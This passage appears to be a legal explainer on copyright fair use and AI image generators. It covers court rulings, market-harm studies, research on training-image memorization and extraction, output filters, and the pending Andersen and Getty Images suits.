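Illustrators may find one passage of the statement useful. As an example of how AI helps small publications compete, the federal government's lawyers described a writer generating an image for an article, "which otherwise might require a photographer or license". They meant this as a benefit to the writer, but they were also telling the court that image generators do, or at least could, take sales from photographers.

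Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, broadly welcomed the Justice Department's filing and agreed that copyright protects expression and does not shield markets from competition. He also noted that the judge is free to ignore the government's view.

### No ruling yet in the OpenAI or Concord cases

Two pending disputes could test Chhabria's theory before any image case does. The litigation against OpenAI combines suits by The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors before Judge Sidney Stein. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and Stein had not ruled on summary judgment when Rijo (2026) published *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* on November 2. Several of the briefs OpenAI quoted argue against the market dilution theory. OpenAI quoted only briefs on its own side and left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation,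 which argued that training was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. News organizations had asked Stein in October not to find the training fair, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

*Concord v. Anthropic* is more important for the California image suits because it is in the same district as *Andersen*. Music publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic has asked her to rule that the training was fair use.

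Anthropic said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers replied that a company without a need for particular works has no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*.

Lee held a daylong hearing on October 21, 2026, but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). The subjects included the publishers' claim that Claude can produce competing work. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing on October 30 she called the company's fair use arguments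 "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue. Her questions on either day are a poor guide to how she will rule.

On November 4, a California judge dismissed a separate set of claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. As of early December 2026, the courts do not appear to have ruled on fair use in either *Concord* or the OpenAI litigation. Copyright owners filed eight more AI suits in November, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

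### What image generators have done to artists' markets

Chhabria expected image generators to greatly affect the market for pictures, but the case record contained no evidence about pictures. Economists have since measured some of the effects, mostly on online platforms where they can observe many jobs or sales.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job posts on a large freelancing platform for work that AI can do with posts for work that depends on manual skills, before and after the new tools appeared. After the release of image generators, posts for image creation fell by 17% relative to the comparison group. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that individual freelancers on another platform got fewer jobs and earned less if they worked in the occupations most exposed to AI. A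 strong record did not protect them, and the best freelancers may even have lost more. This somewhat undercuts Chhabria's assumption that established names are safe, although a highly rated freelancer is much less well known than an author like Agatha Christie.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies sales of existing pictures on a large online marketplace that had begun to accept AI-generated images. The total number of pictures for sale rose sharply, while the number made without AI fell. Buyers benefited from the greater choice. The change in supply is close to what Chhabria meant by flooding, including its effect on people's willingness to make pictures themselves.

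Evidence about illustrators is weaker. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and illustrators, 26% of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI. But only about 800 members answered, and those who had lost work had more reason to respond.

Developers can also point to benefits. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) analyzed more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25% more work, and viewers became about 50% more likely to mark a picture as a favorite. The study did not measure sales, but it is relevant to fair use because *Google v. Oracle* lets a judge weigh public benefits under the fourth factor, and Chhabria thought the production of new expression was the most important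 benefit.

The freelancing and marketplace studies support the claim that image generators compete with human artists, but they would not be enough to win a case. They measure the combined effect of all the generators people used, while a plaintiff has to show what one defendant did. The freelancing studies also largely cover the first year or so after these tools appeared, when the generated pictures were much worse than they are now. Most importantly, none of the studies separates the effect of training on copyrighted pictures from the effect of having image generators at all.

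### Licenses for training pictures

A market for licensing pictures as training data exists. Reuters reported in April 2024 that the stock-photo company Shutterstock had made deals with large technology companies that initially ranged from $25 million to $50 million each. Freepik, another picture company, had licensed most of its archive of 200 million images at two to four cents each. The photo-hosting site Photobucket was discussing prices of five cents to a dollar per photo. Adobe and Getty Images have also trained image generators on pictures they hold or license, and they pay contributors.

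These deals make it harder for an image developer to argue, as Meta did, that licensing is impractical. Publishers did not hold the rights Meta needed, but a stock agency already manages rights in millions of pictures under standard contracts. Sag argues that licensing can work for millions of works but not for billions, and the largest agencies do hold only a fraction of what developers have scraped. Chhabria would be less sympathetic, since he thought that if a company chose out-of-copyright works over paying for others, that would show it didn't need the others very badly.

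The prices also show why artists have more reason to care about dilution than license fees. At Freepik's rates, a developer would pay $12 to $24 for an illustrator's 600 pictures, before the agency took its share, and she might lose more than that from a single missed commission.

### From a whole market to one artist's works

The fourth factor refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", so a fall in demand for illustration in general does not prove that an artist's own pictures lost value. Chhabria applied this strictly. He wanted to know whether generated books competed with Silverman's memoir or with another plaintiff's book on domestic violence, which figures for books in general would not have shown. A stock photographer whose pictures of office meetings sell because they are cheap and adequate is probably much more exposed to competition from generated images than a painter whose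 collectors want her originals.

She must also show that the copying caused the loss. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which developers did not train on copyrighted books, not with a world without AI. Suppose the illustrator completed 40 cover commissions a year before image generators and 28 afterward, and her publishers testify that they used generated covers for eight of the twelve lost commissions. If a generator trained only on old pictures would have taken six of those eight anyway, she lost two covers a year because of the copying. If such a generator could not have made a publishable fantasy cover, she lost all eight because of the copying.

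Models like Adobe's complicate this comparison because they suggest that a developer can build a useful generator without scraping. That weakens the developer's claim that it needed to copy, which could help the illustrator on one fair-use factor. But it also suggests that publishers would have had a good substitute for her in any case, which weakens her claim of harm and could hurt her on another factor.

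Chhabria was not entirely clear about which works to leave out of the comparison. In one passage he imagined models trained on no copyrighted books. In another he asked how the plaintiffs would fare if developers could not copy "those books", which may mean only the plaintiffs' own. The difference could decide a case about an image generator, because removing one illustrator's 600 pictures from a training set of two billion would leave the generator almost unchanged. On the narrower reading, no illustrator could ever show harm, even if the developer had copied every picture on the web and put most illustrators out of work.

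The broader reading fits the law better because *Campbell* tells courts to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. It is also fairer given *Bartz*, where Alsup let Anthropic justify its copying by its need for a huge number of books, without showing that it needed any particular one. If a court judged need by the whole collection but harm one picture at a time, the defense would be almost impossible to defeat. Under the broader reading, the illustrator must still show that generated pictures compete with hers, but not that the developer's copying of her pictures, by itself, caused the harm.

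### Competition in an unprotected style

Chhabria accepted that copyright does not protect style, and under the first factor he dismissed the plaintiffs' complaint that Llama could mimic their writing. Yet under the fourth factor he was willing to count competition from books that share only a subject or genre with theirs. These positions are consistent if a competing work can count toward market harm without containing protected expression, as long as the developer copied protected expression to build the model that generated it.

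The best authority against counting competition from non-infringing output as market harm is Judge Leval's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google*, which gave little weight to sales lost because the search engine supplied readers with facts that copyright doesn't protect. The government's lawyers apply the same reasoning to style and genre, although Google's search engine did not produce books of its own.

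A drawback of counting this kind of competition as market harm is that it would give artists some control over their style. Copyright gives an illustrator no remedy when another person studies her covers, learns to paint like her and charges half as much, but she might have one if a court treats the same covers as harm when they come from a model. This control would extend only to companies that copied her pictures to build the model and lack a fair use defense. A company that achieved the same look from licensed or out-of-copyright pictures would owe her nothing.

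The illustrator's claim is much easier to prove against a company that tunes a generator on her 600 pictures and sells covers in her style to her publishers. Her pictures are the whole tuning set, so there is little doubt that copying them enabled the company to make those covers, and it is competing for her own customers. Chhabria also suggests in a footnote that such training is less transformative, which would give any market harm more weight. She would need other evidence that a general image generator diverts demand for her work, such as records of how often users put her name in their prompts.

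## How much of its training images an image generator keeps and reproduces

A near copy of an artist's picture can plainly take a sale from her, whereas it is disputed whether competition from new pictures counts as market harm. Near copies would also weaken developers' case under the precedents they rely on, since Google showed the public only scattered snippets and Judge Alsup assumed that no infringing text had reached Anthropic's users. A generator that returned whole protected pictures would be more like TVEyes, which let clients watch Fox's programs, than Google's snippet service. The fair-use defense therefore depends heavily on memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a particular training example exactly or nearly so.

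### A few bytes per picture

A developer can argue that its model is far too small to hold its training pictures. Version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, has 890 million weights. Each weight usually takes two or four bytes to store, so the weights take up 1.78 or 3.56 billion bytes in total.

Researchers count the training pictures differently. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give a figure of 160 million. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, write that the developers trained first on over two billion pictures and then on a selection of 600 million. Dividing the size of the weights by each count gives:

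| Training pictures | Bytes per picture (two-byte weights) | Bytes per picture (four-byte weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 11 | 22 |
| 600 million | 3 | 6 |
| 2 billion | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 bytes, and even a heavily compressed one might need 20,000. At 20,000 bytes each, the larger model file could hold about 178,000 pictures if it held nothing else, which is fewer than one in 10,000 of the two billion training images. The model therefore can't be an archive of all its training images, and an artist who tells a court that it is will probably lose on that point.

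The average number of bytes per training image doesn't show how much a model stores from any particular image. The weights could retain nothing retrievable from almost every picture and 20,000 bytes' worth from each of a few. A hundred such pictures would take up two million bytes, or about 0.1% of a 2 GB model file. A model also needs to store a poster only once, however many copies were in the training set, and if it can already draw faces and skies, it needs less extra information to reconstruct a particular face against a particular sky. Finding out whether a model kept a given picture requires testing the model.

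### The first searches for copies

Carlini and colleagues looked for near-exact copies where they most expected to find them. They picked out the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates and gave each one's caption to Stable Diffusion 500 times, which produced 175 million pictures. Each attempt started from different random noise, so the results should normally have differed. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorized picture and compared the result with the training set. They measured the distance between two pictures *a* and *b* like this:

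$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the color values at the same point in each picture, and *d* is the number of values. The distance is 0 for identical pictures and at most 1. The researchers counted a picture as a copy if the distance was 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it at a distance of about 0.02 from the original.

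The researchers found 94 training pictures that met this standard, and 109 counting near copies they recognized by eye, or about one for every 3,200 captions they tried. Most (58%) were photographs of a recognizable person, and many of the others were products, logos or posters. Other art and graphics made up only about a tenth. About 35% of the pictures had a copyright notice that restricted their use. Another 61% had no explicit notice, but copyright doesn't require one.

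The researchers also tried the 10,000 training pictures that were least like the others, and Stable Diffusion copied none of them. Google's Imagen, a larger model with two billion weights, copied a higher proportion of the pictures tested: 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated and three of the 500 least like the others. Each of those three had appeared only once in its training data.

Somepalli and colleagues used a looser definition, counting a generated picture as a copy if it contained an object that appeared identically in a training picture, apart from minor variations. They generated a picture from each of 9,000 random captions in a set of 12 million training pictures, then used software to search the set for matches. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, scored above the level at which the researchers saw a significant amount of copying. The true rate was probably higher, since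 they searched less than 0.6% of the training data. None of the generated pictures matched the training picture whose caption had prompted it. Adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced a particular sofa about 20% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues' figure of one in 3,200 counts training pictures that the model could reproduce nearly whole. Somepalli and colleagues' figure of 1.88%, which an artist's lawyer will prefer to quote over the lower one favored by a developer's lawyer, counts generated pictures that might copy only one object, such as a sofa. Both teams prompted the models with captions from the training data, but ordinary users mostly type other things, so neither figure measures how often a paying customer receives a copy.

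### Why a model memorizes some pictures and not others

Repetition in the training data is the most obvious cause of copying. Most of the pictures Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although the search was designed to find such pictures. In the other study, the training pictures the model had copied most closely appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random picture. An artist whose work shops and fans have reposted hundreds of times is therefore at more risk than an obscure one.

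A small training set can also lead a model to copy its training images. Somepalli and colleagues trained one model on 300 photographs of celebrities and another on 3,000. Both blatantly copied some of the photographs, even though sets that small were unlikely to contain duplicates. A model trained on all 30,000 photographs in the collection produced similar faces but no exact copies.

The text that accompanies a picture also affects whether a model memorizes and reproduces it. Somepalli and colleagues thought duplication did not fully explain copying and suspected that Stable Diffusion's use of text prompts also contributed. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that pictures are harder to extract from models that take no prompt, because nothing steers them towards a memorized one. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP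 Embeddings* (2026) points to the numerical form into which the software converts a prompt. If an unusual phrase nearly always accompanies the same picture, a model can reduce its training error by linking the two.

How much a model memorizes also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that a model begins to make good pictures after about the same amount of training, however many pictures it is trained on. The amount of training before it begins to memorize those pictures grows in proportion to their number. A developer who stops training between these two points gets a good model that has mostly not memorized its training set.

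That result helps developers argue that memorization is an avoidable fault, not a necessary part of training. Artists can also use it to argue that a developer who trained past the second point could have stopped earlier. However, the theory concerns the training set as a whole, and a picture that appears a thousand times may reach the second point long before the others.

For the illustrator with 600 fantasy covers online, the risk of copying depends on how the defendant trained its model. A general model trained on her covers and two billion other pictures has probably memorized few of her covers, unless other sites reposted them widely. The company that tuned a model on her 600 covers alone used a set about as small as those that led to blatant copying in the celebrity experiment. But tuning an existing model isn't the same as training a new one, so she would need to test the company's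 model and find out how long the tuning lasted.

### Newer models and better tests

The simplest way to reduce copying is to remove duplicate images before training. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on 50,000 tiny pictures. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained the model, the number of pictures it copied fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a bigger improvement in large models such as Stable Diffusion, where they had found a much closer link between duplication and copying.

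Partial copies are harder to prevent than exact ones. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", which are largely intact copies of a training picture with part of it changed. According to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), the changed details may include colors or textures.

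Webster found template copies even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. For example, a shop might photograph one sofa and digitally add 500 different prints to the wall above it. Software that compares whole pictures may keep all 500, and the model is then trained on the same sofa 500 times. The photographer could still have a claim if the model reproduces the room's lighting and arrangement with a new print on the wall.

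Copies are also hard to tell from coincidence, since any two photographs of a red car on a white background look alike. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) uses pictures generated from 300 ordinary captions to measure how much resemblance arises by chance. With prompts known to trigger copying, its test certified 35 of 61 training pictures as memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.5. A cruder estimate of chance would have raised the count to 49. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 copied far fewer pictures at the pixel level, five in one version and ten in the other.

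The same study tested Realistic Vision, a model made by further training Stable Diffusion. It had memorized 30 of the pictures, 29 of which were among the 36 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized. A company that tunes a public model may therefore pass on copies of pictures it never downloaded.

*MMDT* (2025) found memorization more concerning in later versions of Stable Diffusion than in earlier ones, with version 2 the worst of the models it evaluated. The study measured resemblance to training images in both content and pixels, and found that models memorized concepts more strongly than pixels. Six open models in the study tended to reproduce Getty Images' watermark, while OpenAI's DALL-E models did not.

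Most of this evidence concerns older models with public training sets. Outsiders can't easily check a generated picture against training data that a company keeps secret. A plaintiff can ask a court to order access to that data, so the best evidence about commercial generators may come from lawsuits.

### Near copies, characters and style

A generated picture can resemble its training pictures in several ways, with different legal consequences:

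| What the pictures share | Example | Can the output infringe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything | A slightly blurred version of a book cover | Yes |
| An object or layout | The same furnished room with a new print on the wall | Yes, if the shared part is original and substantial |
| A character | Mario in a scene nobody has drawn before | Yes |
| Style | A new battle scene in an illustrator's colors and brushwork | Not for the style alone |

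*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that models generally don't reproduce memorized pictures pixel for pixel, but US law requires only substantial similarity in the protected parts for infringement. The age of the original matters more than the exactness of the copy. Several of the most striking examples in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* show what the model can do, but they are of paintings by Van Gogh and Hokusai, which are out of copyright and free for anyone to copy.

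The same kind of prompt can produce both copies and imitations. Somepalli and colleagues asked for known paintings by about 20 classical and contemporary artists, giving each painting's title and the artist's name. Some results reproduced much of the painting, while others kept the style but little of the content. If the painting is still in copyright, a result that reproduces much of it may infringe, but one that keeps mainly the style probably doesn't, so a court would have to compare each result with the original.

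An image generator can produce recognizable characters even when it has memorized no single picture of them. Its training data may contain thousands of pictures of Mario, including game screenshots, toys and fan drawings, each with a different pose and background. The red cap, mustache and overalls recur in nearly all of them, usually with the word "Mario" in the caption. Learning that connection reduces the training error and doesn't require retaining any one picture exactly. The model learns what a giraffe looks like in much the same way.

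Carlini and colleagues saw the same effect with a real person. When they requested a photograph of Barack Obama, the generator produced a recognizable picture of him, but they didn't count it as memorized because it was very different from every training picture. Copyright protects particular photographs of Obama but not his face, whereas it can protect Mario's appearance. A new picture of Mario may therefore infringe even if a test for copied pictures doesn't detect copying. Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because the training pictures of a character are mostly different from one another.

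This makes the evidence stronger for a film studio than for most illustrators. A studio can enter a character's name and check whether the generator reproduces the character. An illustrator who draws a different warrior for each cover may have a recognizable style but no recurring character that a model could learn from hundreds of images.

### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

If a model can reproduce a picture, its weights may count as a copy of that picture. A developer that published the weights would then be distributing the picture, and everyone who downloaded them would be making another copy.

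The Copyright Act defines a copy as any material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary with the help of a machine. Artists can compare an image generator's weights to a JPEG file, which also discards some detail and needs a program to turn it back into a picture. If a caption reliably makes the generator reproduce a particular photograph, the weights seem to store that photograph too, though less accurately than a JPEG would.

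Developers answer that no part of the model file corresponds to any one picture. Training repeatedly adjusts the same weights for billions of pictures, leaving a set of general patterns. A user may also need the right prompt and many attempts to get a copy. On this view, a model can produce a work without containing it.

Comparing an image generator to a piano works poorly for the pictures that researchers have extracted. A pianist brings the sonata to the piano, whereas Carlini and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion only a caption, so the details of the photograph had to come from the weights. The developers' argument is much stronger for the great majority of pictures, which nobody has been able to retrieve. Deciding the question separately for each work would make sense, and the US Copyright Office took roughly that approach in its 2025 report. An artist would then have to prove that the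 model retained protected expression from her own picture. Carlini and colleagues left the legal question open, noting active discussion about whether this kind of memorization means a model "contains" its training data.

Two European courts reached different results in November 2025. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's works. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorizing song lyrics in a language model was an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

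Neither ruling is final. The English High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* records that the judge allowed Getty to appeal because no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI decision is also under appeal. The two cases differed in their facts as well as the law. The Munich court considered particular lyrics that the model could return, and described them as "reproducibly fixed in the models" (quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

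US judges have said less about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training works. Judge Alsup only assumed that Anthropic's models did, and Judge Chhabria did not analyze whether Meta's did, as Taylor Wessing points out. Alsup excused the copies because they did not reach users, but a developer that publishes a model containing memorized pictures gives the public the weights themselves.

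#### A German court applies US fair use

In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against Suno, a US company that makes an AI music generator. Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the judges applied the four US fair-use factors, according to PPC Land. They compared the way the model retained songs to MP3 and JPEG compression, and found that the training was not fair use because the model generated copies of works it was trained on. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the judges in those cases had seen no comparable copies in the output.

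The plaintiff was GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Its staff gave the generator each song's original lyrics, title and a musical style, but no melody. They needed 176 identical prompts to get a match for the hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and between four and 124 for the other songs. The court thought even one match in 176 prompts would affect the market, because the service had 2.21 million visitors in one month. That inference is weak, because few ordinary visitors paste in the complete lyrics of an existing hit.

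The Munich judges' main reason for distinguishing Alsup's ruling is sounder. He had left open what should happen if infringing output reached users, and they thought it had in their case. Their decision has no authority in California, and JUVE Patent reports that Suno is considering an appeal. The judges also limited their decision, writing, "Not all models memorize their training data."

### What filters change

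A developer can try to prevent copies during training, in the finished model, or while the model generates a picture. The developer can also screen users' requests and the resulting pictures.

Developers can try to limit memorization during training by removing duplicate pictures or using differential privacy, which limits and blurs each picture's effect on the weights. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, lists both as defenses, but when Carlini and colleagues tried differential privacy on a small model, the training failed. Developers can also process a finished model to make it "unlearn" certain pictures. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes a method that works during generation, changing the guidance that would otherwise steer the result of a memorized prompt towards the training picture.

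Companies often rewrite prompts to keep image generators from reproducing copyrighted characters. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) describes how services such as DALL-E do this, so that someone who asks for Mario gets a picture of a plumber. A rewritten prompt may still produce the character, since a description such as "a video-game plumber with a red cap and a mustache" can generate Mario without using his name. The study therefore proposes combining rewriting with a negative prompt, which tells the model what to leave out.

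Effective filters can help a developer considerably on the third and fourth fair-use factors, as they helped Anthropic, because a copy that no user can obtain won't replace a sale. Filtering also helped Stability AI in England, where Getty dropped its claim over the generated pictures after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Stability was still liable over Getty's watermarks, which are trademarks, but the law firm Paul Weiss thinks it might have avoided all liability by filtering those better.

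Filters address only part of an artist's case. They don't undo the copying done during training or prevent new, non-infringing pictures from competing with the artist's work. A developer that adds a filter after a complaint may still be liable for images its users received earlier. A list of blocked characters is also evidence that the developer knew its model could draw them, which makes it harder to argue that copies that get past the filter are accidental.

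Since the developer has the burden of proving fair use, it should be able to show how well its filters work. Google and Meta could both cite the results of hostile tests. The developer of an image generator could run similar tests on the plaintiff's pictures, prompting with the original captions and with descriptions that avoid blocked names, and making hundreds of attempts for each. If it publishes the model's weights, it should run the tests without the filters, because users can remove them.

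## Andersen, Getty and Disney: the pending suits over image generators

Judges in California will soon have to consider evidence about what particular image generators copy, reproduce and replace. Artists are suing the companies behind the best-known models, including Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney. In separate suits, the photo agency Getty Images is also suing Stability AI, and several film studios are also suing Midjourney. Each suit has its own judge and evidence, so two judges could disagree about whether training the same model was fair use.

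### Andersen v. Stability AI

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists filed the first of these suits on January 13, 2023. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt. Runway helped create Stable Diffusion, and DeviantArt is an online art community with its own generator, DreamUp. The artists argue that every "new" picture these tools make is an infringing derivative work, according to the case summary *Andersen, et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*.

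In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in Andersen v. Stability AI but let the artists amend it. Two of the three artists had not registered their copyrights, which American artists normally have to do before they can sue. Orrick allowed Andersen to proceed with her claim that Stability AI had copied her registered works for training. He doubted the artists' claim that every generated picture is a derivative work of the training pictures, even if it looks like none of them.

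The artists then added more plaintiffs, including the fantasy painter Grzegorz Rutkowski. In August 2024, Orrick let their copyright claims proceed against all four companies in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, he found two theories plausible: that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in an altered form, and that a company distributes those works when it distributes the model. Both theories depend on whether the model really contains the works. Orrick was ruling only on the complaint, so he left that question for summary judgment.

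Orrick also allowed a claim that Stability AI had encouraged others to infringe. He thought comments by its chief executive could plausibly show this intent, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). The chief executive had described Stable Diffusion as 100,000 gigabytes of pictures compressed into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. That description may help prove the company's intent, but it is poor evidence of how the model works, since two gigabytes can't hold that many pictures. Orrick permanently dismissed the artists' claims that copyright information had been removed from their works, because the generated pictures were not identical to the training pictures.

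The theory that the model is a copy matters more for some defendants than for others. Stability AI publishes its weights, so if the weights contain an artist's picture, the company has distributed that picture to everyone who downloaded them. DeviantArt's generator runs on Stable Diffusion. If DeviantArt did no training of its own, the artists may have no case against it unless the model contains their works. Midjourney keeps its weights private, and its defense will depend more on whether copying the pictures for training was fair use.

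#### Artists' names in prompts

In January 2024, The Art Newspaper reported that leaked lists named more than 16,000 artists whose work Midjourney had allegedly used for training. The plaintiff artists had included part of those lists in their suit. Users often type an artist's name to get pictures in that artist's style, and Rutkowski's name became a popular prompt soon after Stable Diffusion came out.

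Such prompts could help the artists prove both copying and harm. If prompting with an artist's name reliably produces her style, the training data probably included her pictures with her name in the captions. Someone who types her name presumably wants something like her work, which makes it easier to argue that the generated picture replaced one of hers. The prompts don't prove that the pictures infringe, because copyright doesn't protect style. A developer can also argue that many people who type a famous painter's name would never have paid for a painting.

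The artists have separate claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, including one for false endorsement. In June 2025 the court held that they did not need the training data to prove false endorsement, according to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Fair use under Section 107 of the Copyright Act is no defense to a trademark claim, so Midjourney could win the copyright dispute over training and still face a trial over its use of the artists' names.

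#### The timetable and the proposed class

Orrick has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice in 2026, from November 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027, and then to September 29, 2027. Opening expert reports are due on December 8, 2026, and the motions on June 17, 2027. PayAuthors quotes him as writing, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." He has not set a trial date.

On the same day in September, Orrick will hear the artists' request to represent a class. If he certifies one, a ruling on fair use could bind many artists who never appeared in court. Otherwise it will bind only the named artists, as Judge Chhabria's ruling for Meta covered only thirteen authors. The purpose of the training is much the same for every artist, but market harm varies, which could be an obstacle to certification. A cartoonist might lose readers, for example, while a fantasy painter might lose commissions.

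### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty has more than 600,000 contributors and served more than 708,000 customers in a year, according to Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025). Getty found over 12 million links to its pictures in the LAION lists that Stability AI used to download images, and it alleges that Stability AI copied those pictures and others from Getty's customers' websites. Its copyright claim uses 25,647 registered photographs as examples. At the maximum of $150,000 per photograph for willful infringement, the award could in theory reach about $3.85 billion.

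Stability AI says it trained Stable Diffusion on parts of a collection of billions of publicly available pictures, and that the models learned statistical relationships between words and visual features. In Getty Images and Stability AI's *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the company calls the result "a transformative tool for human creativity, not a database of copies." It names fair use as its chief defense.

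US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely abroad, so Getty also has to prove that Stability AI made copies in the United States. Getty alleges that some of the training took place in California and that employees there worked on the models. But it has told the court that some of Stable Diffusion's developers are in Britain and Germany, and that it may need evidence from them.

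#### Distorted watermarks

Some outputs in Getty's complaint carry garbled versions of its watermark. One user wanted a drawing of the northern lights and kept getting night photographs marked with Getty's name. Another asked for a photograph of two girls hugging and also got a watermark. Getty also placed one of its photographs beside a generated picture to show the resemblance.

The distorted Getty watermarks in some generated pictures are good evidence that Stability AI trained on Getty's pictures, but weaker evidence that the model stores any particular photograph. Getty puts nearly the same mark on each of its public previews, so a model can learn the mark from millions of pictures. The watermarks also don't show that a generated picture replaced a sale, since a customer who needs a clean photograph can't use one with a distorted logo across it. To show lost sales, Getty would do better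 to rely on generated pictures that have no watermark and that an advertiser would accept.

Judge Trina Thompson ruled on some of Getty's claims in April 2026 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). She dismissed a claim that Stability AI had supplied false copyright information by generating the watermarks, but let Getty amend it. The statute requires intent to assist or conceal infringement, and Getty seemed to concede in its own complaint that the marks were accidental byproducts of memorization.

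Thompson allowed Getty's trademark and unfair competition claims to go ahead. Stability AI argued that one of them was really a copyright claim. She disagreed because Stability AI was distributing its own pictures with Getty's mark on them, which could mislead people about the companies' relationship whether or not Stability AI had copied a photograph. Stability AI had not asked her to dismiss the main copyright claim, so she did not rule on fair use.

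#### A licensing business with its own generator

Getty has licensed millions of pictures and other digital assets for AI and machine learning. With the company Bria, it also offers its own image generator, trained only on licensed material. Few illustrators could show a similar record of licensing or a similar product.

If Thompson finds the training transformative, *Tresóna* will prevent Getty from counting unpaid license fees as market harm. Getty's licenses would still be evidence that developers can get pictures lawfully, which weakens any argument that Stability AI had to scrape them.

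An illustrator may struggle to show that copying caused her loss, because a model trained only on licensed pictures might have taken the same work from her. Getty could have a stronger argument because it sells such a model, so some of Stability AI's customers might have come to Getty instead. The Third Circuit noted a similar fact in *Ross*, where Thomson Reuters trained its own AI products on the headnotes Ross had copied.

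Getty still has to prove losses. In its complaint, Getty cites an estimate that people had made more than 12.5 billion pictures with Stable Diffusion models by 2024, and Reddit users who said they no longer buy stock photographs. The estimate shows how widely people use the models, but not how many of those pictures replaced a sale by Getty. Stability AI has asked for evidence of lost sales and for information about Getty's own AI tools.

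The harm will probably vary from picture to picture. One of Getty's examples shows Lake Oroville in California nearly dry during the drought of 2014, and another shows a drummer in silhouette. A newspaper reporting on the drought needs a photograph of the real lake, but an advertiser who wants a drummer may accept a generated one.

Thompson set a summary judgment hearing for July 13, 2027, eleven weeks before Orrick's, and a jury trial for January 18, 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). If both hearing dates hold, she may rule on Stable Diffusion before Orrick does. Her schedule also called for private mediation by October 19, 2026. A settlement before the hearing would end the suit without a fair-use ruling.

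### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney

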